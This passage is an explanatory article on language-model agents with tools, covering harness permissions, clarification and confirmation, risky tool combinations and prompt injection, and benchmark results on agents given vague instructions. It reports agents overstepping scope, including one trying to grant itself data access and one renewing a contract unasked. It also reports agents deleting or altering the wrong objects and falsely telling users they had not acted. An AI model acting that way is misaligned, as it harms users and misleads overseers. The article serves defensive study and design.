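# Tool access in language-model agents: what it lets them do, and what users must clarify, permit and confirm

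## What sets an agent with tools apart from a system that only classifies?

A language model takes in text and produces text. If a user asks it to email the landlord about a leak, it writes a draft that the user still has to send. With tools, the model can send the email itself. A tool is an external function that the model can call, such as a file editor, a command line, a mail account or a payment service. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it chooses a tool call, receives the result and chooses again until it stops.

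Agents save people work, but a misunderstanding can do more harm when the system can act on it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) published description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that takes "clean up my desktop" as an instruction to delete all the files. A chatbot that misread the request the same way would only have given bad advice. OpenAI wants the assistant to work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intent and to ask questions where appropriate.

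Software that asks users questions before giving an answer is older than these agents. The simplest kind, the interactive classifier, is a good starting point because it asks questions but takes no actions.

### The interactive classifier

An interactive classifier may ask the user questions before it picks one label from a fixed list. For example, a support system might sort complaints about home routers into 20 fault categories. A user types that the internet keeps dropping. The system asks whether this happens on every device, then what colour the router's light is, and returns "faulty cable". Two yes-or-no answers can separate at most four groups, so unless the questions offer several answers each, the system has to use the user's opening description to rule out many of the 20 categories.

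Yu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions*, built a system of this kind and set out the mathematics. The system holds a probability for every label. It starts from the user's first message $x$, and after each answer it multiplies the probability of a label $y$ by the chance of hearing that answer if $y$ were correct:

$$p(y \mid X^t) \propto p(y \mid x)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} p(r^\tau \mid q^\tau, y)$$

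Here $q^\tau$ is the question at turn $\tau$, $r^\tau$ is the user's answer, and $X^t$ is the whole exchange up to turn $t$. The formula assumes that an answer depends only on the question and the true label, not on anything said earlier. Yu and colleagues concede that this is unlikely to hold in real conversations, but it simplifies the calculation. The system next asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the label the most.

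A small neural network decides at every turn whether to ask another question or stop and answer. In training, it earned 20 points for a right label and lost 10 for a wrong one and half a point for each question. Under this scoring, one last question raises the expected score if it increases the chance of a right label by more than about 1.7 percentage points, because half a point is one sixtieth of the 30-point difference between a right and a wrong label.

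Asking helped a good deal. Human users described a phone problem, and the system had to find the matching help page in a collection that came from 517 troubleshooting documents of the American carrier Sprint. It found the right page 30% of the time from the first message alone and 57% of the time with questions. On a second task, naming a bird species from a description, accuracy went from 20% to 45%. The choice of question mattered as much as the asking: with simulated users, random questions left accuracy on the help pages at 39%, against 38% with no questions, while well-chosen ones brought it to 79%. (The simulated users were evidently easier to serve than the real ones.)

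Even at its best, the system gave more than four in ten human users the wrong help page. A user who gets the wrong page reads it, sees that it does not fit and tries something else.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is the software around the model. The harness sends the model the user's request together with descriptions of the available tools. It runs the model's tool calls, applies permission rules and shows prompts to the user. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its coding agent in these terms, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model.

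"The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*. The model emits a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, and other software carries the request out. The model receives only a description of the tool and whatever result comes back, not the tool's code. Users can easily miss this division of labour because they see only one assistant.

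OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives a simple example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model responds with a call to a weather tool, with "Paris" as the location. The developer's application runs the function and returns a temperature of 25 degrees, which the model reports to the user in a sentence. This changes nothing except what the user knows. The guide's sample code also includes a function that sends email, with an address and a body as its arguments. Both calls consist of a function name and arguments, and the format doesn't indicate that the email is harder to take back.

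Most real tasks need more than one call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a programmer's request to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. (Tests are small programs that check whether other code works.)

1. The harness passes the request to the model. The model proposes a command that runs the tests, the harness executes it, and the output shows three failures.
2. With that output in its input, the model calls a tool that reads auth.ts and the file of tests. The harness returns the contents of both.
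3. The model proposes an edit, and the harness changes the file. The model then calls for another test run, and all three tests pass.
4. The model writes a short message to say that it has fixed the bug. The message contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Bolin adds that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before replying to a user's message, and that the reply may be a question instead of a report. Yu and colleagues gave their classifier at most five turns. Anthropic's kit for building agents has no limit on rounds unless the developer sets one.

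Before running a tool call that the model has proposed, the harness can check a rule or stop to ask the user. If the call is refused, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refusal therefore blocks one call without ending the task, which a user who clicks "deny" may not expect.

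### Labels and side effects

The designer of the router system wrote out all 20 categories before anybody used it, so she can check what would happen if the system chose each one wrongly. Nobody can do this for every action an agent might take, even one with only a few tools. OpenAI advises developers to offer a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, and choosing one of them is a classification. But the model also has to fill in the arguments, and an email body can contain anything. One of the tools may be a command line, through which Claude Code can run any command the user could type, as Anthropic explains in *How Claude Code works*. The agent can also combine calls into sequences, and each additional tool increases the number of things it could do.

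The user is no better placed to write the list. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that no user can fully specify in advance every permission an agent may need, because the possible actions are too many and depend on context, and new sub-goals come up during the work. They do not measure this, but even the small repair above supports their argument. The programmer asked for passing tests, and which lines had to change became clear only after the agent had run the tests and read the files.

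The more important difference is that an agent's mistake can be a side effect, which is a change that a tool call makes outside the conversation. Bolin points out that a coding agent's output is not limited to its messages, and that the main output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. By the time the user reads the closing message, the change has already happened. A wrong label from a classifier is only a proposal, which a person can ignore. For example, someone who bought a new cable yesterday will not believe the label "faulty cable".

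How much this matters depends on whether anyone can reverse the change. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that this method covers only file changes, not actions that affect remote systems such as databases. Restoring a file also can't recall an email that has already been delivered.

The difference is one of degree, and it depends more on what the output is connected to than on the model. A company could connect its fault categories to a dispatch system, so that the label "faulty cable" sends out a technician without anyone approving it. That classifier would have side effects too, but only 20 of them, each chosen by a designer. An agent whose tools can only look up the weather, meanwhile, can do little damage.

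A classifier's task is also easier because its subject doesn't change during the work. The router has the same fault before the first question as after the last, and the answers change only the system's estimate of that fault. The formula above relies on this. An agent changes the thing it is working on. The second test run gave a different result because the agent had edited the file first. If the agent had misread the request when it made that edit, it would have continued from a file that was already wrong, and each later call could have carried the error further.

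### What carries over

When an agent is unsure, it can still ask, as the classifier does. It can also abstain by ending the loop without a call, much as a support system can hand the customer over to a person. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as choosing at each step between asking the user a question and executing a tool call. Its example is the request "cancel my subscription". The user may have several subscriptions, may want a pause or a permanent end, and may want it now or later. Each reading leads to a different call with different consequences.

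Their scoring closely resembles that of Yu and colleagues. The agent earns one point if the executed call matches what the user meant, and each question lowers the score. All mismatches count the same, so an agent that pauses the wrong subscription gets the same score as one that permanently cancels it. A flat penalty is reasonable for help pages, because one wrong page wastes about as much time as another, but it fits an agent badly. A question can only improve a classifier's answer, whereas an agent's question may also prevent harm, so its value depends on what the call would do as well as on how unsure the agent is.

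Still, an agent should not ask about every detail, because that would hand the work back to the person who delegated it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls for a model in agentic settings to fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. It is hard to tell which missing details an agent may fill in without asking.

### Clarification, permission and confirmation

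Suppose that a user tells an agent with a mail tool: "Send the report to the team." Three separate matters may be open.

One thing an agent with tools may not know is what the user wants. Suppose a user asks it to send a report to the team. The folder holds a draft and a final version, and "the team" could mean the five people on the project or a department list with sixty names. Asking the user which they mean is a clarification, and the answer changes the content of the tool call.

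Another question is what the agent is allowed to do. The user may never have allowed it to send email, or may have allowed it to write only to addresses inside the company. A permission is the user's approval of one action or a class of actions. The user may have given it months ago, without any report in mind.

A confirmation is the user's approval of one particular action that is about to happen. For example, after the agent has written a message, attached a file and entered five addresses, the user looks at the result and agrees to send it.

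Clarification, permission and confirmation can each be present without the others. An agent with permission to send mail inside the company can send the wrong draft to the whole department without breaking a rule, because the permission covers any internal message. Asking the user which version to send would have prevented the mistake, as would asking for confirmation, provided the user checked the attachment. Conversely, a user may specify exactly which report to send and which five people should receive it, but the harness may still block the message because no rule allows the mail tool. A human assistant would have taken "send the report" as permission, but the wording of a request has no effect on a harness that applies fixed rules to tool calls.

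Products blur the lines between clarification, permission and confirmation, sometimes for good reasons. When a user clicks "always allow" in a prompt about one action, they also permit all later actions of that type. Anthropic's documentation describes separate mechanisms in its developer kit. The model can use a tool to ask the user questions, and the developer can list tools that run without a prompt. If no rule covers a call, the harness in its default mode triggers a function in which the application can ask the user for approval. If the developer hasn't supplied that function, the harness refuses the call.

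The question tool differs from the rest because the model has to decide to use it. An agent that does not notice the two versions of the report will not ask about them. *Learning to Ask* (2024) found that models at the time tended to make up a missing argument rather than ask for it. The harness, by contrast, can apply an allow list or require approval even when the model sees no reason for doubt.

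The safeguards that companies have built into their products are also mostly forms of permission and confirmation. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Users can set boundaries in 16 of them, such as which folders the agent may touch, and can write rules for the agent's behaviour in 14. Both let users grant or withhold permission in advance. Fifteen systems ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent works. Wang and colleagues did not count the systems whose agents ask what the user meant, because their survey concerns security and its five categories of mechanism do not include clarifying questions.

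## How does each new tool enlarge what an agent can do?

Suppose an agent has ten tools and each accepts 100 different settings of its arguments. The agent can choose among 1,000 calls at every step, which makes $1{,}000^5 = 10^{15}$ possible sequences of five calls. An eleventh tool with 100 settings adds 10% to the calls per step but about 61% to the sequences, because the increase compounds ($1.1^5 \approx 1.61$). Over 20 steps, the same tool multiplies the number of sequences by about 6.7. In contrast, adding 100 labels to a classifier with 1,000 labels increases its possible outputs by only 10%, no matter how many questions it asks before choosing a label.

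These numbers are too large for anyone to check every course an agent might take, but they are a poor measure of danger. A weather tool that accepts a million place names adds a million possible calls, none of which changes anything. A tool that permanently empties the recycle bin needs no arguments, so it adds only one call. A user needs to know which outcomes a new tool adds to the agent's action set, which is everything the agent could do with its tools, credentials and environment.

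Tools that change things have become more common. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting tools to agents. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent, such as a file. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools in total use rose from 27% to 65%. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not see whether agents then called the tools, so the figures are only a rough guide to what agents did.

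### Combinations of tools

A tool that reads private mail can't by itself make anything public, and a tool that posts to the web has no access to the mailbox. An agent with both can publish a private message. If $R(T)$ stands for the outcomes an agent can reach with a set of tools $T$, then for any two sets of tools

$$R(A) \cup R(B) \subseteq R(A \cup B)$$

and the right-hand side can be larger. The leak belongs to $R(A \cup B)$ but to neither $R(A)$ nor $R(B)$.

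*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden capability, can reach it when their abilities are combined. This can happen with as few as three capabilities, which in the mail example are reading the mailbox, posting to the web, and leaking, which requires the other two. The proof depends on this joint requirement. If every capability followed from a single other one, the combined agents could reach only what one or the other could already reach alone. A reviewer who approves tools one at a time therefore has no guarantee that the whole set is safe. The proof shows that such gaps can exist, but not how common they are.

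The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and an eleventh adds 10 pairs and 45 triples. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), advises security teams to review each capability alone and in combination with others. Most combinations are harmless, so it helps to know which ones to look for.

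In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent three things together: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate externally. He attributes the danger to the fact that language models follow instructions in whatever they read and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from a stranger's. An attacker can hide instructions in text the agent will read, which Willison named "prompt injection", and an agent with all three may obey them and send private data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. A single tool can supply more than one of them. A mailbox, for example, contains both private data and messages from strangers.

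Companies have usually fixed such vulnerabilities in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leak out. Willison points out that they can't do this for a user who combines tools from different makers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things, so an agent that could delete files on instructions in a stranger's email breaks the rule even if it sends no data out.

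Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that has all three properties. Its developer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, run it without private data, let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. An email assistant could do little without private data, and Meta's example of that option is a test environment.

Both rules are about attackers. Meta warns that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. In one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent that reads only trusted sources may change production systems, the ones a business runs on, without breaking the rule. The agent can still bring those systems down if it misreads a trusted engineer's request.

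### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, uses the term "excessive agency" to cover mistakes as well as attacks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the term as the vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever caused the model to malfunction. This can arise when an agent has functions its task doesn't need, more permissions than the task requires, or the freedom to take high-impact actions without a check. For example, a developer may want an agent to read documents in a repository but install a ready-made tool that can also modify and delete them.

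Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection stayed first, although OWASP concedes that it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the company Zenity, who supports the project, interprets the list as showing that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Still, the ranking gives some reason to worry about what an agent can do even when nobody is attacking it.

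### General-purpose tools

The tools in the opening count had 100 settings each, but a shell, or command line, accepts any text. Keyboard characters can form more than $10^{39}$ different 20-character strings. Most are not valid commands, but the valid ones can start any program on the machine that the account is allowed to run.

A shell or a browser is in effect many tools. What an agent can do with either depends on which files its account can open, which networks the machine can reach, and which passwords or keys are available to it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that researchers tested 1,709 lists of forbidden shell commands and found at least 69% of them fragile. Listing forbidden commands is therefore a weak substitute for limiting what the shell can reach.

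General-purpose tools also make it harder to tell what a user has refused. As Stein explains, ChatGPT can get into someone's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the login details, or by running code with an access token. A user who declines the Drive tool but gives the agent a logged-in browser has still given it access to her files. Stein found that tools for operating a whole computer or browser drove most of the growth in action tools.

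OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where they can. For an agent that needs to save its output, it recommends a tool that only writes files instead of a shell. This works when the developer knows in advance what the agent will need. With a coding agent, those needs often become clear only partway through the job, so developers give it a shell.

### Borrowed authority

A tool runs under an account, and the account's rights limit what the tool can do. Often the account is the user's own, so the agent can do anything she can, including things she would never consider, such as deleting ten years of mail at once.

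Some agents have more access rights than the person they work for. OWASP describes a tool that is meant to read the current user's documents but connects through a privileged account that can open every user's files. Security specialists call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone gets it to use its privileges for the wrong party.

An agent can overstep without anyone intending it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala recalls testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. This is one anecdote about an unnamed system, but it shows how an agent can treat a remark about a deadline as a reason to do more than anyone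 asked. If such an agent has an administrator's rights, the attempt can succeed. The log then shows the administrator's account, so nobody can tell later who wanted the access or whether anyone approved it.

Narrower rights don't solve the problem entirely. OpenAI imagines an agent that processes a company's invoices and tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, in which case no payment rule would stop it. But renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. In OpenAI's comparison, an employee would recognise a new commitment and refer it to someone else, and conventional software would stop because the case falls outside its rules. The agent, however, can see that renewal would help with its task, and it can pay.

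### Kinds of action by effect

Users and developers can sort an agent's actions by what they change:

| Kind of action | Example | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open a personnel file | Nothing has changed, but the agent has the contents and could pass them on |
| Draft | Write a reply and leave it unsent | The user discards it |
| Reversible write | Move a file to the recycle bin | The user restores it, if she notices in time |
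| Irreversible write | Delete a file that has no backup | The file is gone |
| Act towards third parties | Send an email or pay a supplier | Someone else has the message or the money, and the user may need their help to put things right |

You can't tell from a tool's name which row its actions belong in. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible if the computer keeps deleted files for 30 days, but irreversible if it doesn't keep them. A single connection to a mail account may allow actions in every row. OpenAI therefore warns companies that approving a familiar service is different from approving every action it offers.

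Read access is usually the safest kind of tool access on its own, but it can expose sensitive data when the agent also has a way to send that data out. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses, with a person approving each message before it goes out. By then the agent may already have read sensitive records, and approving the messages doesn't prevent those records from leaving by another permitted route.

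OpenAI suggests that companies look for the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is necessary. If a person must approve every message and the agent has no other way to send anything out, that outcome is an unsent draft. If nobody has to approve, it could be a message to every customer. The two agents may have the same tools and access to the same data, but the consequences of a mistake by the second reach much further and are harder to undo.

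The kind of action doesn't show how much is at stake, either. Paying two pounds and paying 200,000 pounds are both acts towards third parties. Stein estimated stakes from O\*NET, an American database of occupations, by looking at how consequential decisions are in the jobs each tool supports. Most action tools served medium-stakes work, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast. This method is useful for comparing thousands of tools, but it can't distinguish a small payment from a large one made with the same tool.

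### Tool annotations

A harness needs information about what a tool does before it can decide whether to ask the user. The tool's maker can provide four hints, which indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes may destroy something, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether it interacts with anything outside a closed system (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the maker provides no hints, the defaults are that the tool writes, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches outside a closed system.

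With these hints, a harness can run a read-only tool without asking the user, but ask before running a destructive one. When an agent cleaning up old files calls a deletion tool, the user can first see a list of the files the tool would delete.

However, the hints come from whoever wrote the server, and the protocol doesn't force a tool to behave as described. A server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. During the review of the proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client, the application that connects to the server, could use a flag that it couldn't trust. As a compromise, clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the developer reference, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. In practice,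 most clients treat a server as trusted once someone has installed it, so a user who installs one to try it out has vouched for its descriptions, probably without realising it.

Hints can mislead even when a tool's maker is honest. A maker could reasonably mark an email tool as non-destructive because sending a message deletes nothing, but the sender can't take back a message that someone has already read. Hints can also become outdated. OpenAI warns that an update may add write access to a connector that can only read today.

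A hint about one tool can't describe the risk of combining it with others. Whether searching a mailbox is risky depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. Contributors to the protocol have proposed further annotations, including ones for how sensitive and trustworthy data is. A harness could then detect that the agent has read something a stranger wrote and require approval for later actions. This would still depend on accurate descriptions, and the protocol's maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment) wherever a user needs a guarantee.

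### An office assistant gains five tools

Suppose that Ruth, who manages a small architecture firm, gives an assistant five tools, one after another.

Ruth begins with **calendar reading**. The assistant can now tell her when she is free and which meetings clash. It can also see that she has a hospital appointment on Tuesday. Reading the calendar changes nothing outside the conversation, and if the assistant gets a time wrong, she can check the calendar. She has to decide only once which calendars it may read, because asking her before every look would make the tool pointless.

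**Mail reading** lets the assistant find the messages behind a meeting and prepare Ruth for it. The assistant can also draft replies in the conversation for her to copy and send herself. But it reads much more text from strangers than it did with the calendar. By Meta's count, it has two of the three properties, untrustworthy input and private data. Ruth must now decide which mail it may see. She might exclude the folder with staff complaints, because she can't undo the assistant's reading of them.

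With **mail sending**, the assistant can contact third parties, and it now has all three of Meta's properties. Combining the tools also lets it do things that no single tool allows. For example, it has no tool for changing the calendar, but it can effectively cancel a meeting by writing to everyone who planned to attend.

Ruth asks the assistant to tell people that Thursday's meeting has moved. The calendar lists eight people, two of whom work for a client. The assistant finds in the mailbox that the meeting moved because the firm is about to lose another contract. If it includes this reason to be helpful, it will disclose confidential information to a client without any attacker being involved. Ruth now needs to see the recipients and text before a message is sent. She could let routine messages to colleagues go without a check, but this one also goes to people outside the firm.

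**File deletion** adds an action that may be irreversible, and the other tools give the assistant new ways to choose the wrong file. Ruth asks it to delete the drawings that the client has already received. The assistant searches her sent mail, finds a message with the subject "Final drawings" and deletes the matching files. If the attachment was an older version, the newer drawings are gone. When the assistant could only read mail, the same error would have produced a wrong answer. Ruth needs to confirm which files it will delete, unless they go to a recycle bin from which she can restore them. (Real agents have deleted data that their users needed, and the next section describes some of these cases.)

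So far, Ruth could write a fairly complete list of the kinds of thing the assistant can do. The **shell** makes that list out of date, because the assistant can now rename, overwrite and copy files, install programs and change settings. If the computer has a network connection and stored passwords, the assistant may also reach the firm's accounts with other companies, even though Ruth never connected those accounts to it.

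The shell also weakens the arrangements Ruth has already made. It can delete files without the deletion tool, so a confirmation attached to that tool no longer covers every deletion. It may also be able to send data out without the mail tool. Whether Ruth should allow the shell depends on what it can reach, so she has to decide which folders, networks and passwords to make available to it, and then which commands need her approval. Someone who runs an office may well need help with both decisions.

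### Taking a tool away

If Ruth regrets giving the assistant the mail-sending tool, she can tell it not to send anything, or she can remove the tool. The instruction makes some actions less likely, but the assistant can still take all of them. Removing the tool can reduce the set of outcomes the assistant can bring about, and can never add to it.

Lübken (2026), in *Don't Make Your Agent Guess*, argues for removal with a similar case. A developer tells an agent to draft an email but not send it, then gives it a mail account that can send. Lübken advises assuming that the agent will eventually use any tool it has. He offers no measurements, and he has an interest in this conclusion because he founded a company that sells restricted data access for agents. But the weakness he describes is real. Wang and colleagues make the same point about rules that users write for an agent in plain language.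 The agent has to interpret and obey the rules itself, which they call "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

OWASP compares several remedies for an assistant that is meant to summarise incoming mail but can also send mail. The developer can choose a tool that only reads mail, connect to the mail service with read-only rights, or require the user to press "send" on every message. With read-only rights, the mail service blocks sending even if the model or the tool's maker makes a mistake. Requiring the user to press "send" keeps the assistant more useful, but the user has to read each message before sending it.

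Removing a tool is more reliable than instructing the agent not to use it, but it works only if the agent has no other route to the same outcome. Taking away the mail tool achieves little if the agent still has a browser logged in to the mail account, so someone has to check what the remaining tools can do together.

Restricting an agent also makes it less useful. Meta admits that some sought-after uses will not fit its rule, such as background work where stopping to consult a person would be disruptive. OpenAI warns that controls hindering legitimate work can push people towards alternatives with less oversight. For example, an employee whose approved assistant can't send mail may connect her account to an unapproved one.

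Lübken thinks the drawback of narrow tools is often smaller than it looks, because they leave an agent with less to guess. A model can infer more about its job from a tool that fetches a given customer's open sales opportunities than from one that accepts any database query. He also suggests splitting broad tools. For example, an agent can create drafts freely, but the harness makes a separate send function available only after the user approves a draft. This suits office mail, where drafting and sending are easy to separate.

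Without a shell or a test-running tool, the coding agent that repaired auth.ts could still have edited the file, but the programmer would have had to run the tests herself after every attempt.

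## What do agents do when an instruction leaves something out?

Ruth asked her assistant to delete the drawings that the client already had, but she didn't name the files. The assistant used a message in her sent mail to guess which ones she meant, instead of asking her. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents guess in such cases, mostly by giving coding agents incomplete instructions and recording what they do.

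### Which action, which object, how far

"Deal with the Hartley invoice" doesn't specify the action, because the user might want the agent to pay the invoice or dispute it. "Pay the Hartley invoice" doesn't specify which invoice if Hartley has sent two. Even with a single invoice, the instruction might not specify what else the agent may do to pay it. If the account holds too little money, the agent doesn't know whether it may transfer some from savings.

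*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays overdue tickets. The user might equally have wanted it to reject the request or just report it. The paper distinguishes this from a plain error, such as sending Daniel $30 when the user said to request $30 from him. That instruction had no gap, so the agent had no reason to ask.

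She and her colleagues also distinguish underspecified instructions from ambiguous sentences. A sentence is ambiguous if its words have several meanings. An instruction is underspecified if its words and the available context don't settle what the user wants. "Pay the Hartley invoice" is therefore complete if the inbox contains one Hartley invoice, but may be underspecified if it contains two. Users can't always spot the gap by rereading their request, because they may have forgotten the other invoice. The agent can sometimes find the missing information by searching, without asking the user.

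### Guessing the object

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a test built from 69 kinds of job in running and maintaining software, such as deleting old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each kind of job is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

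Each job had 32 versions of the instruction, combining four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of clarity about the object, and two settings. Descriptions of the object ranged from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several candidates. The setting was either a contained development system or a shared production system, where a mistake would affect other people and nobody could undo it. The 69 jobs gave 2,208 prompts in total. The files, the tools and the one action that counted as safe stayed the same across all 32 versions of a job, so any change in behaviour came from the wording.

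Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness with confirmation of individual actions switched off. Nobody could stop a bad action, so the results show the agents' own judgement, not the safety of a product that asks for confirmation. After each run, a program compared the system with its state before the run. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent had done the intended thing to the intended object and nothing more.

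Across the five combinations, agents touched the wrong object or did more than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but the range over all runs, including those in which the agent took no action, is 27.0% to 46.3%. This was still more common than safe success in every combination, where safe success rates ranged from 15.5% to 36.8%.

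The effects of the three changes in wording were very different:

| Change in the instruction | Agent acted | Safe success, when it acted | Wrong object, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object: exact name → vaguest phrase | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Action: clearest → vaguest | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
| Setting: development → production | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

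The design partly explains why safe success collapses when the object is vague, since an agent that acts can then be right only by luck or by a good inference from what it finds. It is more worrying that agents still acted in about 60% of these runs. Ji and colleagues found in the logs that agents picked a plausible object from their surroundings and went ahead without checking which one the user meant. Leaving the action vague did less harm, because an exact object often made it clear what the user wanted done.

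Even when the instruction gave the object's exact name, agents went beyond what the job needed in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, for instance by using a command that was too broad. How often they went too far also varied by type of system. They did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs in areas such as code repositories and release files, where a job changes one item, compared with 59.8% for deployment and traffic and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. Many services share the settings in those last two areas, so an edit meant for one service can affect the others.

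### How often agents ask

Agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of UnderSpecBench runs, depending on the model and harness. The lowest rate came from DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and the highest from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in Claude Code. Haiku asked nearly as often in OpenCode (38.3%), so much of the difference comes from the model.

How often an agent asks also depends on the harness. A small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own harness, Codex, but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode. In OpenCode it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run without asking anything, so the job was unfinished and the user had no way to help. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it, but they did not test this by adding or removing such a tool.

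Agents asked more as the object became vaguer. A vaguer action had a less regular effect. With Haiku in Claude Code, the share of runs with a question rose from 30.2% at the clearest level to 63.1% at the third and then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent that can see four candidate branches can ask which one to delete, whereas a vague wish gives it nothing definite to ask about. If they are right, agents ask least reliably where the user has said least about what she wants. (A later section covers methods for teaching them to do better.)

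### Holding back only when they should

An agent that never acted would make no mistakes on UnderSpecBench, but it would also have no successes. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed so that an agent can't score well by always acting or always stopping. The test has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should go ahead. The other differs by a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, two contradictory records or a broken tool.

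The agent passes a pair only if it does the complete task and declines or asks about the altered one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act can be expected to pass at most a quarter of the pairs.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted but only 59.1% when they should have held back. If the two abilities were independent, we would expect models to pass about 48% of the pairs ($0.806 \times 0.591 \approx 0.476$), which is close to the actual average. How well a model does a task is therefore a poor guide to whether it will notice when it shouldn't do it.

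Individual models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one that was right more often when it should have held back (79.0%) than when it should have acted (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash was right in 91.7% of the tasks it should have done but in only 43.6% of those it should have left alone.

Averaged over the models, the pass rate was about 51% when the change removed a detail the agent needed and about 39% when it made the action ambiguous. This fits the pattern of questions in UnderSpecBench, where agents also seemed to notice a missing object more easily than unclear intent.

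Some agents noticed the problem too late. One task asked them to cancel a flight and book a new one, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they mentioned the contradiction, which would have left a real traveller without a flight. In 2.6% of the runs in which they should have held back, agents carried out the critical action and then told the user they had not, so a user who believed them wouldn't know there was anything to fix.

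Agents sometimes failed even when they had the information they needed. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool result contained the warning, but the agent continued anyway.

### High stakes made little difference

The agents in UnderSpecBench acted on underspecified instructions about as often on production systems (64.0% of runs) as on development systems (65.5%). A new employee told to "delete the old one" would probably check more carefully if the system was live. The test had only two levels of stakes, compared with four for the action and the object, so this result alone might mean that the cues about the stakes were too faint to affect the agents.

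However, Liu and colleagues found much the same thing with different tasks and mostly different models. About half of their tasks asked the agent to change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the others asked only for information. When agents should have held back, they replied with a refusal or a question in 63.0% of the tasks that asked for a change and 62.0% of those that asked only for information. In the most extreme case, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped the payment.

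Agents seem to respond far more to what is missing from an instruction than to how much harm a wrong guess would do. This is a poor policy for an agent with powerful tools. In the scoring described earlier, Suri and colleagues count pausing the wrong subscription the same as cancelling it for good, and these agents behave roughly as if the two mistakes were equally serious.

### Going further than the request

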